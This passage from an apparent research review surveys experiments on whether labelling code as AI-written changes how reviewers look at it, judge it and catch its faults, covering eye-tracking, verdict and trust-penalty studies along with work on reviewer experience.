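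Other studies have found similar mismatches between where reviewers look and what they report. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked 37 students to review six Java patches (small bug fixes), each labelled as high or low priority and as written by a senior or junior developer. Students spent more time and visual effort on high-priority patches and distributed their attention differently depending on the author's labelled seniority, but they said neither label had influenced their decisions. In an earlier study by Ford and colleagues, which Wilson (2021) describes in *Beyond the Code Itself*, programmers evaluating pull requests looked at social signals about the contributor more than they remembered doing.

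Labels about human authors also redirect attention, so a shift in gaze under an AI label is not necessarily a reaction to AI. The mismatches also cast doubt on the 12 participants' accounts of what they looked for. Some may have described their beliefs about AI code rather than what they did in the session, and some of the 20 who reported no change may have changed without noticing.

Khojah and colleagues could have run a better test with the same material by comparing how often reviewers found logic faults and quality problems with and without the label. They had seeded both labelled and unlabelled code with faults, such as a wrong variable or function call, and with signs of poor design, such as duplicated code and unexplained numbers. However, they chose not to score detection, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance, which may have made them less careful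 than usual. Researchers with access to the participants' comments and verdicts on each file could still attempt the comparison. It would reveal little about integration problems, because the study's code had no links to other files and came without tests.

### Earlier studies of machine-written code

The earliest of these experiments predate modern coding models. *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020) studied 37 computer science students as they reviewed 60 small pull requests in a brain scanner with a built-in eye tracker. Before each pull request, the students saw a picture of its supposed author: a man, a woman, or a computer avatar representing an automated repair tool. People had written all of the changes, and different students saw the same change attributed to different authors.

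Students accepted 78.0% of changes with a machine label, 79.7% of those with a man's picture and 84.4% of those with a woman's. These differences were statistically significant but small. The acceptance rate for machine-labelled changes was about four percentage points below the average for the two human labels, but less than two points below the rate for changes attributed to men. The researchers did not score whether each change was sound, so we cannot tell whether the extra rejections of machine-labelled changes were correct.

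The students' remarks were more negative than their verdicts, with 23 comments that the machine-generated changes were worse and 8 that they were better. That supports the first link, lower trust, but the gaze data do not support the second. Among the 24 students with usable recordings, the author label had no significant effect on overall fixation counts, fixation time or saccade length. Students spent an average of 21.7 seconds on changes attributed to machines and the same on those attributed to men. However, the limit of 25 seconds per change left them little time for extra effort. The brain-imaging analysis compared male and female reviewers' responses to men's and women's code, so it has no bearing on distrust of machines.

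Bertram and colleagues gave reviewers more time and a more realistic task. Ten students each spent up to ten minutes on each of six patches to a Java charting program, and could explore the whole project. The researchers randomly attributed three patches to a repair tool called jGenProg and three to an invented developer. Most results hardly depended on the label:

| | Machine label | Human label |
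|---|---|---|
| Patches accepted | 60% | 52% |
| Accuracy of the review | 65% | 60% |
| Time per patch | 348 seconds | 350 seconds |
| Average fixation | 254 milliseconds | 232 milliseconds |
| Average saccade | 102 pixels | 104 pixels |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though with ten participants the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. But students did look in different places, spending more of their time on the code when the label named a person and more on the tests when it named a machine.

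This is the clearest sign in the gaze research of reviewers shifting their attention without changing their total effort. The shift may have been sensible, because repair tools of that period often produced patches that passed the available tests without properly fixing the bug. Distrust does not obviously explain it, since the students rated machine-labelled patches lower for readability and style but higher for overall quality, and said they would rather give a critical task to the machine. Khojah and colleagues could not have seen the same shift because their participants had no tests to look at.

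### When knowing the source helps

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used code that an AI had actually written. The researchers prompted GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, into making 12 errors across three Java projects. In one project, a zoo program, the code for creating a lion tried to give it feathers. The 28 participants, mostly students, had 20 minutes per project to find and repair the errors, and could use Copilot to help. The researchers told half of them that an AI had written the code. Eleven of the other 14 said afterwards that they had not realised this.

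Disclosure apparently made participants work harder, which helped them repair more errors. The informed group repaired 57.7% of the errors and the uninformed group 44.6% (p = 0.042). Informed participants also reported more effort and averaged 254 seconds of fixation time per project, compared with 207 in the other group. They seemed to search more actively, for instance by tracing where the program used a function, though that difference was less certain (p = 0.078).

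The informed group did better on eight of the 12 errors, the same on three and worse on one. If knowing the source had severely narrowed their search, they should have done worse on more of the errors that people don't expect from an AI. The errors were fairly varied, including missing cases, wrong values and poor logic. But each group had only 14 people, so one extra success changes a group's score on an error by seven percentage points. This makes the result for any single error weak evidence, and the study was not designed to compare expected errors with unexpected ones.

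Some participants described checking selectively. One said they would trust a language model with a series of similar blocks of code but double-check its logic, and another would concentrate on structure because the model probably handles syntax well. The eye tracker recorded a different shift, with informed participants spending 49 seconds per project on the written instructions and uninformed participants spending 67 (p = 0.029). Less time on a specification could make a reviewer more likely to overlook a missing requirement, but in this experiment the informed group still repaired more errors overall.

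The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers made many statistical comparisons and treated results with p-values up to 0.10 as partially significant, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The informed group also tended to use Copilot more, which may have contributed to their success. Every piece of code that participants had to validate contained at least one error, so the study could not measure how often disclosure leads people to reject sound code. The researchers also did not establish that the informed group distrusted the code. Knowing that Copilot wrote it may have helped just by suggesting what kinds of mistakes to look for.

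### People who look less at AI code

Programmers sometimes look at code more briefly when working with an AI than with a human partner. For *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) asked 21 students to build a text version of the game Minesweeper, partly with Copilot and partly with a human partner. The 15 students with usable gaze data looked at each word or symbol of code for an average of 585 milliseconds when working with Copilot, 696 when they typed while a partner watched, and 664 when the partner typed. Al Madi also saw some students accept Copilot's suggestions with little or no inspection, and warned of complacency.

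*An Eye for AI*, a study of 35 professional and student developers, found that programmers never looked at about half of an AI tool's suggestions. A programmer who already knows what to type next can ignore a suggestion, so not looking at it doesn't necessarily mean trusting it.

Both studies observed people writing programs, not reviewing someone else's. A programmer with a half-finished game wants to finish it and sees the suggestions as help, while a reviewer's task is to look for faults. The code in Al Madi's experiment also differed between conditions, which may explain some of the gap. Still, these results give reason to doubt that experienced developers treat all the AI code they handle with the suspicion they show in a review.

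### From gaze to missed errors

Eye-tracking studies provide reasonably good evidence that people check code more closely when told that a recent AI tool wrote it. Looking time rose in both experiments that told people a language model had written the code, by up to 60% for practitioners reviewing a complex segment and by 23% overall for participants repairing Copilot's errors. The evidence that people also check more selectively is much weaker. Attention moved from code to tests in one study and away from the instructions in another, but no study has shown that distrustful reviewers look more at the places where they expect an AI to fail and less at everything else.

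Even clear evidence that reviewers' gaze narrowed would not establish that they missed more errors. A reviewer can miss a fault by never looking at it, by looking without recognising it, or by recognising it and deciding not to object. Gaze data can show only the first. In the gorilla experiment, for example, some radiologists looked at the gorilla without noticing it. When the fault is a missing part, gaze data cannot show even whether the reviewer looked at it, because there is nothing to look at.

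Time spent looking at code seems to be related to detecting bugs. Khojah and colleagues cite a study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Breadth may matter too. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by Uwano and colleagues in which students who first scanned the whole program found defects faster. Neither finding concerns AI labels, but together they suggest that extra review time helps most when reviewers spread it across the code.

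A direct test would need to record gaze and score errors in the same experiment. *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs* (2025) did both, but without AI labels. It had 21 programmers each spend one and a half to two hours looking for memory bugs, and compared where they looked when they succeeded and when they failed. Adding provenance labels and a wider range of faults to this design would connect the third link of the claim to the fourth. Label experiments that score only verdicts cannot make that connection.

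Studies like these may also be possible outside the laboratory. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov et al., 2026) presents a prototype that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer has looked at, and for how long. If reviewers agreed to keep these records, their team could check whether anyone had looked at the lines that caused a fault discovered weeks after a merge.

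## Experiments on how an AI label changes reviewers' verdicts

If reviewers reject more of an agent's pull requests than a colleague's, they may be prejudiced against AI, or the agent may have written worse code or taken on harder tasks. Researchers can separate these causes by showing everyone the same code and randomly varying only whether the label says a human or an AI wrote it. Because the labels are random, the people who see an AI label should resemble, on average, those who see a human one. If the two groups reach different verdicts, and the gap is too large to be chance, the label must have caused it.

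Even then, the cause may be a reasonable inference. Suppose a line has an oddity that is five times as common in faulty changes as in sound ones. A reviewer who believes that 10% of colleagues' changes are faulty should, on seeing that line in a colleague's change, put the chance of a fault at 36%. If the same reviewer believes that 20% of an agent's changes are faulty, the chance for the agent's change is 56%. A reviewer who rejects any change that is more likely than not to be faulty would then reject the agent's change and accept the colleague's. Whether that is unfair depends on whether 20% of the agent's changes really are faulty.

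In an experiment, this reasoning would show up as a lower criterion. To detect it, researchers need to include both sound and faulty code and record reviewers' verdicts on each.

### Accepting or rejecting a suggested revision

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. Its 385 participants reviewed a set of changes that included a suggested revision, which is replacement code that someone proposes in answer to a reviewer's comment. Developers on GitHub can accept such a suggestion with a single action. Some participants saw a correct revision and others an incorrect one. The label attributed the revision to a person or an AI, and the surrounding code was simple or complex.

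Singh and colleagues call accepting an incorrect revision over-compliance and rejecting a correct one under-compliance. When the revision has an AI label, these are over-reliance and under-reliance.

Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no statistical evidence that it mattered more in complex code than in simple code.

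The researchers had expected complexity to increase mental load and push people towards rules of thumb and ready-made suggestions. The extra misses are consistent with this explanation, but misses alone do not show whether complexity changed participants' criterion or their sensitivity.

This is the most direct evidence on overflagging from a label experiment, because it includes people's decisions about code known to be correct. It counts against the fifth link of the claim, at least as an effect of the label alone. Khojah and colleagues' participants spent more time looking at complex code when it had an AI label. This result suggests that the extra time might not have changed many verdicts, though the people and tasks were different.

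### Ratings by Microsoft engineers

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 447 full-time software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four pieces of code, making 1,788 reviews in all. The reviews took place in October and November 2025. Each commit message, a short note that accompanies a change, ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". A header gave the fictional author's name, picture and rank, which was either Level 1 (the most junior) or Principal.

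Each engineer saw two authors who had used AI and two who had not. Three of the code samples came from earlier research and each contained two or four seeded faults. The fourth, a tic-tac-toe game written by an AI, had none.

The engineers rated each sample's quality, readability and security, and then its author's competence. The AI sentence had no detectable effect on either set of ratings or on the number of comments on the code. On the combined competence scale, where one unit is roughly a standard deviation, the estimated effect was −0.034 (95% interval −0.130 to 0.061).

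Rank did affect the ratings. Engineers rated Principal authors 0.178 higher than Level 1 authors on competence, and rated the same code 0.148 higher when it was attributed to a Principal author. In an earlier study of more than two million reviews at Google, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that junior engineers had about 2.6 times the odds of heavy pushback that much more senior engineers had. Butler and colleagues estimate that bias on identical code could account for about a third of that gap, but they treat the figure as very rough because one study measured ratings and the other measured pushback.

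The comment counts are weaker evidence against overflagging than they may seem. A comment can point out a real fault, raise a false alarm or suggest a clearer name, and the counts do not distinguish between them. A reviewer who missed one more seeded fault and raised one more false alarm would leave the same number of comments. For 45% of the reviews, the researchers also required at least one comment, which would hide any difference between none and one. A further reason for caution is that rank changed the ratings without changing the number of comments, so ratings are evidently not a reliable guide to how often reviewers object.

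### Penalties for people who use AI

Gai and colleagues showed 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company Python code that another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. The code was identical, but engineers who thought the author had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower, according to *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025). *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) gives the average competence ratings on an 11-point scale as 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it, a standardised difference of 0.31. Ratings fell by 0.83 points for female authors and 0.41 for male ones.

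The engineers' average ratings of the work's quality, 7.02 and 6.90, did not differ significantly (p = 0.265). The experiment therefore shows that people thought less of an engineer who used AI, but not that they thought less of the code. If anything, it is slight evidence against overflagging, though nobody had to accept or reject any code.

The penalty came from engineers who had not adopted the company's own AI coding tool. They took off 0.90 points, while adopters showed no significant change. Gai said in an interview for HR Reporter's *'Competence penalty'* that senior male non-adopters imposed the penalty most often. Changes often need a senior engineer's approval, so this group has more influence than its size alone would give it.

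Schilke and Reimann tested how disclosing AI use affects trust across many kinds of work. Ober (2025) describes their 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after a similar disclosure. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed its output. According to *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, from the journal that published the experiments, the effect goes beyond algorithm aversion and appears whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory.

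Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, attribute the loss of trust to doubts about legitimacy, meaning whether someone is working properly. In their experiment, disclosing AI use made a person's way of working seem less typical, then made the person seem less committed and finally less authentic.

These experiments support the first link of the claim only indirectly, because they measure trust in the person who used AI rather than in what the AI produced. A reviewer deciding whether to merge a change has to judge the code itself. That code may work even if the programmer lacks commitment, and the reviewer can check it.

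### Switching patches after learning who wrote them

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) recruited 111 Master's students from software security courses at three universities and 14 professionals from three companies to choose between pieces of code. They excluded people who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks, which left 79 students and all 14 professionals.

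Participants examined four real security holes in open-source Java programs, including one that let a specially made image file trap a program in an endless loop. For each hole, they compared two patches, chose the better one and explained why. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch in each pair and a large language model the other, and let them choose again. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had actually written all eight patches. The researchers had tested each patch and reviewed it by hand to confirm that it could close the hole without otherwise changing the program's behavior.

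The students were three times as likely to abandon their chosen patch if the questionnaire attributed it to an AI:

| Switched to the other patch | Chosen patch attributed to AI | Chosen patch attributed to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 19.0% (30 of 158) | 6.3% (10 of 158) |
| Professionals | 7.1% (2 of 28) | 7.1% (2 of 28) |

The students' result is the best evidence in these experiments for overflagging. They had judged a sound patch to be the better of two, and some switched to the other after learning only who had supposedly written each one. But switching didn't require them to call the first patch faulty, and it had little downside because the other patch was also sound. A real reviewer who rejects a sound change usually creates more work for someone. Participants were also asked to choose again right after the authorship was revealed, which may have suggested to them that it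 ought to matter.

In more than 70% of the explanations for their second choice, participants gave no opinion of the patch's source. Most of these explanations repeated the original reasons, mainly how well the patch fixed the vulnerability and how easy it was to understand.

The experiment is too small to show that professionals are less biased than students, despite the professionals' identical rates. If professionals switched away from AI patches as often as students did, a group of 28 decisions would still include two or fewer switches about 8% of the time.

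### Does distrust fade as AI use becomes normal?

The five sets of results differ in what people judged and in what the label told them:

| Experiment | What people judged | What the label described | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | A suggested revision | A revision by a person or an AI | None detected |
| Butler and colleagues | Code and its author | An author who had AI help or did not | None detected |
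| Gai and colleagues | Code and its author | An author who had AI help or did not | Lower competence ratings, no significant change for the work |
| Schilke and Reimann | People in various kinds of work | A person who used AI | Less trust |
| Iannone and colleagues, students | Two sound patches | A patch by a person or an AI | More switching |
| Iannone and colleagues, professionals | Two sound patches | A patch by a person or an AI | None detected |

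Butler and colleagues think familiarity with AI is one likely reason they found no penalty. Of their participants, 97.8% used AI to write code at least occasionally, and 81.2% used it in code reviews. At the company that Gai and colleagues studied, only 41% of engineers had used the AI tool at all in its first year. The standardised penalty was 0.02 among engineers who had adopted the tool, compared with 0.46 among the others. AI users at both companies therefore applied little or no penalty.

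By contrast, Reimann told Ober that in his research with Schilke, trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), the two researchers write that a positive view of technology reduced the effect only slightly. In another experiment, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers evaluated other people's accuracy and reliance on AI. They marked people down for relying on AI more heavily, although they had just been judged for it themselves.

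The comparison between users and non-users is also hard to interpret because engineers choose whether to use an AI tool, and those who think it is for weak programmers are less likely to try it. Their low opinion may be why they did not adopt the tool, in which case using it would not necessarily change their minds. If a company then made the tool compulsory, the penalty might remain even though nearly everyone would be a user. Researchers could test this by giving the tool to a random half of the non-users and repeating the label experiment with everyone a few months later.

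Familiarity could even increase distrust. People who use an agent every day see it fail, and in forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people lost confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes. Whether this happens with coding agents presumably depends on how often they fail. Butler and colleagues collected their data a year ago, when agents were weaker, and still found no penalty.

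On Schilke and Reimann's account of legitimacy, the part of the penalty that comes from AI use seeming unusual should shrink as more people use AI. The part that comes from suspecting the person of avoiding effort could last longer. But Butler and colleagues had engineers rate how lazy, irresponsible and ready to give up each author seemed, and the AI sentence made no detectable difference.

Among programmers, the penalty probably weakens where nearly everyone uses AI. But the evidence comes from comparing different people at different companies, and none of these experiments followed the same reviewers as their habits changed. Schilke and Reimann consider it an open question whether the penalty will fade.

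### AI as a tool and AI as the author

The sentence in the Microsoft experiment described a person who had used AI to help, remained responsible for the code and could presumably explain it. The machine label used by Huang and colleagues described a program working alone, and their student reviewers accepted slightly fewer changes with that label. Butler and colleagues suggest that this difference between the descriptions may explain why only Huang and colleagues found a penalty.

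That explanation cannot account for the whole pattern. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the AI label described where the revision came from, and the experiment did not find support for an effect. Gai and colleagues described AI as an engineer's assistant and found a penalty. Butler and colleagues report an argument by Schilke and Reimann that people trust someone who discloses AI help less than they trust an AI agent doing the same task alone, because shared authorship makes it unclear who is responsible.

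The distinction still limits how far the Microsoft result applies to coding agents. When an agent opens a pull request by itself, reviewers may have nobody to ask about it, and a sentence about AI assistance does not recreate that situation. The researchers also wrote that sentence themselves. Claude Code and other agents now add a standard line to commit messages that names the AI as a co-author, and reviewers might react to that line differently.

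### Rating a person and judging code

Differences in what people are asked to judge explain more of the disagreement. Gai and colleagues asked the same engineers about the same code under the same labels, and found that the AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence but not of the work's quality. Differences in familiarity or wording can't account for that contrast.

Judging engineers as less skilled because they used AI may not be prejudice. Even when the code is equally good, code written with help is weaker evidence of the engineer's own skill. A manager would reasonably draw the same conclusion if the help had come from a senior colleague. According to Çıtak, participants credited male authors with 40% of the AI-assisted work and female authors with 35%, so they evidently thought the AI had done most of it. The gap between men and women is harder to defend, since the code and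 the stated help were identical.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, accuracy influenced a worker's ranking most, but a worker who was 10 percentage points less accurate could still rank higher by relying less on AI. This would be a strange way to decide which code to merge, because the result matters more than how much credit the author can take for it.

Reviewers' opinions of an author can affect how they judge the author's work, as when Microsoft engineers rated junior authors' code lower. A competence penalty might therefore eventually lead to overflagging, for example if a reviewer comes to expect poor work from a colleague who often uses AI. In Gai and colleagues' experiment, any such effect on ratings of the work was too small to detect.

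An AI label can still affect verdicts when people are judging code. The students in Iannone and colleagues' experiment reacted to the label when choosing between patches. They had two plausible options and often little experience of security work, so they may have used authorship to choose between them.

### How visible the label was

A label can affect only the people who notice it. In the Microsoft experiment, the AI sentence appeared in the commit message without an icon or highlighting. Butler and colleagues did not include a question to test whether participants noticed it (a manipulation check). Instead, they searched the optional written feedback for mentions of AI, which appeared in 28 of 238 responses about code with the AI sentence and 7 of 236 about code without it. Some engineers had clearly noticed the sentence, but the feedback does not show how many, because others could have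 noticed it without mentioning it.

The share of engineers who noticed the label matters because those who missed it dilute the average penalty. Butler and colleagues' interval allows a penalty of at most 0.130, less than half the roughly 0.28 that Gai and colleagues' penalty would be on the same scale. But if only 40% of the engineers noticed the label, an average penalty of 0.130 would mean a penalty of about 0.33 among those who did. The Microsoft result rules out a penalty as large as Gai and colleagues' only if at least roughly half the engineers noticed the label.

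Reviewers may have reacted more to the author's rank than to the sentence about AI partly because the rank was more visible. It appeared beside a name and picture in a header that stayed on the screen throughout the review, while the sentence about AI was part of the message below.

The effect of an AI label may depend on how detailed it is. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. Readers trusted the articles with detailed disclosures less, but gave similar trust scores to those with one line and those with none. The Microsoft sentence resembles the one-line disclosure, while the highlighted comments in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study, which included a date and a prompt, were closer to the detailed one.

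On average, readers checked the sources least with no disclosure, more with a one-line disclosure and most with a detailed one. The one-line disclosure did not lower their trust scores. If code reviewers respond in the same way, a label could increase effort, the second link of the claim, without causing the distrust that is supposed to produce that effort. This could not be detected from Singh and colleagues' verdicts or Butler and colleagues' ratings.

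Even a prominent label may have little influence. Iannone and colleagues showed the authorship of the patches on a separate page of the questionnaire, but most participants still chose patches and explained their choices without referring to it.

### What a missing effect can rule out

Failing to find an effect is strong evidence against one only if the experiment was likely to detect an effect large enough to matter. Suppose Singh and colleagues' 385 participants were divided evenly, so that about 96 judged a correct revision under each label. If an AI label doubled the rejection of correct revisions from 10% to 20%, as lowering the criterion did in the earlier worked example, an experiment of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would require about 200 people judging correct revisions under each label.

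The result doesn't rule out a doubling of false alarms, which would be a serious burden for a team that receives hundreds of correct changes a week. But it makes very large effects unlikely. If reviewers rejected 10% of correct revisions from people and 40% of those from an AI, an experiment of this size would almost certainly have found the difference.

An average can also hide opposite effects. An AI label might make sceptics stricter and enthusiasts more lenient, leaving the overall rejection rate unchanged. Whether a pull request was accepted would then depend on who reviewed it. Researchers could test for this by measuring each reviewer's trust in AI before the experiment and analysing sceptics separately.

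They would need to do so in any case to test the claim about distrust. Reviewers learn from a label where code came from, but they may or may not distrust the code as a result. Nearly all the Microsoft engineers wrote code with AI themselves, and many may not have particularly distrusted it. Their results are evidence against the first link for reviewers like them, but offer little evidence of how reviewers who distrust AI would behave.

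These experiments could also miss selective scrutiny, because a reviewer like the narrow sceptic described earlier might leave the usual number of comments and give the usual ratings. Butler and colleagues have some of the data needed to check for it, since their samples contain eight seeded faults and the engineers attached their comments to particular lines. Matching the comments to the faults would show whether the AI sentence changed which faults the engineers found.

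## Which errors reviewers catch and miss, and whether experience helps

No experiment found so far measures both how well reviewers catch each of several kinds of seeded fault and how much each reviewer trusts AI. The closest, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), recorded the kind of each fault and each reviewer's experience, but it used code written by people and did not measure trust in AI.

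### Reviewing with a list of suspected faults

The 29 participants averaged 11.4 years of programming experience, and all but one worked as professional developers. They reviewed small programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe, in which the researchers had seeded 48 faults. Some faults made a program do the wrong thing, but most made it harder to maintain, for instance by duplicating code or leaving documentation that contradicted the program.

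Participants did some of the reviews from scratch. They started others from a review by ChatGPT (using the then-current GPT-4), which they could edit, cut or add to. For the rest, they started from a complete list of the seeded faults, which the researchers had compiled but presented as automatically generated. Each condition produced 24 reviews.

| | From scratch | From ChatGPT's review | From the complete list |
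|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded faults reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of the seeded faults on average. Participants kept 89% of its points and found hardly any seeded faults that it had missed. If they had also searched as well as the people who started from scratch, and what they found had been independent of what ChatGPT found, the final reviews would have contained roughly 70% of the faults. Full independence is unrealistic because some faults are obvious to everyone, but the reviews would probably still have contained more than 50%.

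The extra issues in these reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the seeded faults, 1.8 for the other problems that people found from scratch, and 1.6 for ChatGPT's other points, though agreement between the two raters was modest. One serious fault that ChatGPT missed was in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

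A typical review covered about as many lines with ChatGPT's help as without it. But reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review tended to comment on the lines it had flagged, while those who started from scratch commented on different lines from one another. A team that gave two reviewers the same automated review would therefore gain less from the second reviewer.

Distrust did not cause this narrowing. The participants had a list that pointed to particular lines, and they trusted most of it. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, describes the same pattern in other work with automation, where people accept wrong recommendations and overlook problems that the system failed to raise. A sceptic who believes that AI gets logic wrong expects a kind of fault but doesn't know where it is, so this belief may steer attention less strongly than a comment on a particular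 line.

The experiment still shows that experienced professionals can limit their search to places where they have been given a reason to look. They were no less confident and did not finish sooner, although they spent some of their time reading and checking the comments they received. However, Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, with 85 participants, in which existing review comments helped people find specific types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

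The results provide little evidence about which kinds of fault reviewers miss. Tufano and colleagues found no significant differences between kinds, but their estimates were very imprecise. The odds of finding a logic fault could have been anywhere from less than a hundredth to more than three times the odds for the baseline kind.

### Telling reviewers what kind of fault to expect

Expecting a particular kind of fault can greatly help reviewers find it, even when nobody points them to the line. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review code that contained security weaknesses. The weaknesses were an error message that gave away sensitive information and an unsafe method of encryption. Participants who learned that the researchers were interested in security were eight times as likely to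 detect the weaknesses as those who received no special instructions. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when tailored to the code.

Presumably, many of the reviewers who missed the weaknesses knew enough to recognise them but were not looking for them. Braz and colleagues describe earlier work in which many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it once researchers told them the code contained one.

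If an AI label makes reviewers expect logic errors, they might find more of them for the same reason, which would be a benefit of suspicion. For scrutiny to be selective, reviewers must also catch fewer faults of other kinds. The eightfold gain concerns only security, so it doesn't show whether they do.

Reviewers' attention can also depend on incidental details such as file order. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. A reviewer may therefore miss a fault in an agent's pull request simply because it is in the last file.

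### Does experience help?

Among the 29 professionals, programming experience made no detectable difference to finding seeded faults. The published estimate implies that ten more years of programming would multiply the odds of finding a fault by between 0.55 and 1.3. The true range is probably wider, because each person judged many faults, but a large benefit looks unlikely. Participants' confidence in their reviews was higher by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale for each additional decade of experience.

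Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar result with AI-written material. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true, such as "this list is sorted", and raises an error if it is false. Some researchers hope that developers can review a few assertions about what a program should do instead of reading the whole program. The 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, judged assertions that older OpenAI models had written about 26 short functions, with one correct and one incorrect assertion for each function.

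Participants caught 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and rejected 26.1% of the correct ones. These hit and false-alarm rates give a d' of about 0.6, compared with 1.53 for the neutral reviewer in the earlier worked example. The programmers' c of about 0.3 means they were somewhat reluctant to object, despite their false alarms. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

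The balance between misses and false alarms varied widely by function. One function took two lists and returned the items they shared, sorted and without repeats. For that function, 92% of participants accepted the correct assertion, but only 10% caught the incorrect one, which failed when the first list contained a repeated item. For a function about matching parentheses, 82% caught the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. The same group of people could therefore look far too trusting or far too suspicious, depending on which function a researcher chose.

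Kaufman and Murali then watched ten more developers think aloud. Assertions tended to be easier when participants could compare them with the documentation clause by clause. One developer noticed this way that an assertion left out a requirement for whole numbers. A reviewer with a written specification can therefore find omissions by checking for requirements that nothing in the code matches.

Participants spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they let through. The extra time may have helped them find the error. They may also have spent it confirming an error they already suspected, since developers in the think-aloud sessions who suspected a mistake often worked through an example to confirm it.

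Programming experience did not predict participants' accuracy, nor did Python skill, practice with assertions or use of language models. But participants were 27 on average and most had ten years' experience or less, so the study provides little evidence about veteran programmers. It also included no human-written assertions for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI authorship affected participants' judgment.

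### Experience and the use of sound AI code

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested whether skilled or wary programmers reject good AI code more often. Their 173 participants tried to solve a JavaScript programming problem by themselves. They then received a solution from ChatGPT and could revise their own using all, part or none of it. The researchers measured adoption by how closely the final program resembled ChatGPT's.

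All of ChatGPT's solutions were correct, so participants who refused them were either under-relying on ChatGPT or preferred their own equally good code. Only seven participants left their programs unchanged. Expertise (p = 0.253), fear of AI code generators (p = 0.921), and acceptance of them (p = 0.280) had no significant effect on adoption. The acceptance measure included a question about trust.

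People adopted more of the code when it came with explanatory comments (p = 0.027), with no sign that this effect depended on expertise. In the study by Kaufman and Murali, comments did not improve accuracy, and incomplete comments made people more confident than they were with none. Together, these results suggest that an agent's explanation can make reviewers more willing to accept its code without helping them judge it. Li and colleagues could not test whether comments also make people accept faulty code.

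The null result for trust counts against the fifth link of the claim, that reviewers flag sound code as faulty, but the result comes from favourable conditions. Participants could run ready-made tests and see within seconds whether ChatGPT's solution worked. They were also writing programs, so they had a reason to want help, and half had three years' programming experience or less. A senior reviewer who has no decisive test for an agent's change must rely more on judgment, so distrust could have more effect. A literature review, *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), mentions developers who rejected correct AI code because it was complex or unexplained.

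No experiment found so far compares how often expert and novice programmers accept faulty AI code and how often they reject sound AI code. Research in other fields shows a clearer pattern. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people without tutoring experience made teaching decisions with advice from an AI. The novices followed bad advice more often, but the tutors sometimes rejected good advice. Because the AI was usually right, the novices were more accurate overall. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that more experienced radiologists were also more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

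Radiologists and tutors usually form their own opinion before they consider the AI's. The programmers in Li and colleagues' study had also just attempted the problem themselves, yet nearly all of them used the AI's code. They had ready-made tests, which plausibly explains the difference, since radiologists have no equivalent. If so, expert under-reliance should be strongest for the parts of a change that tests do not cover, such as its design.

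### Too little suspicion while writing code

By contrast, several studies of programmers at work found that they trusted AI-written code. Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025) describes an experiment in which 19 students worked on a programming task, 12 in pairs with each other and seven with GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot were more likely to accept suggestions without evaluating them, while the human pairs asked each other more critical questions. Sven Apel, who led the research, attributes this to complacency.

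The comparison is small and may exaggerate the gap, because programmers usually voice their doubts about a partner's idea but can check a Copilot suggestion in silence.

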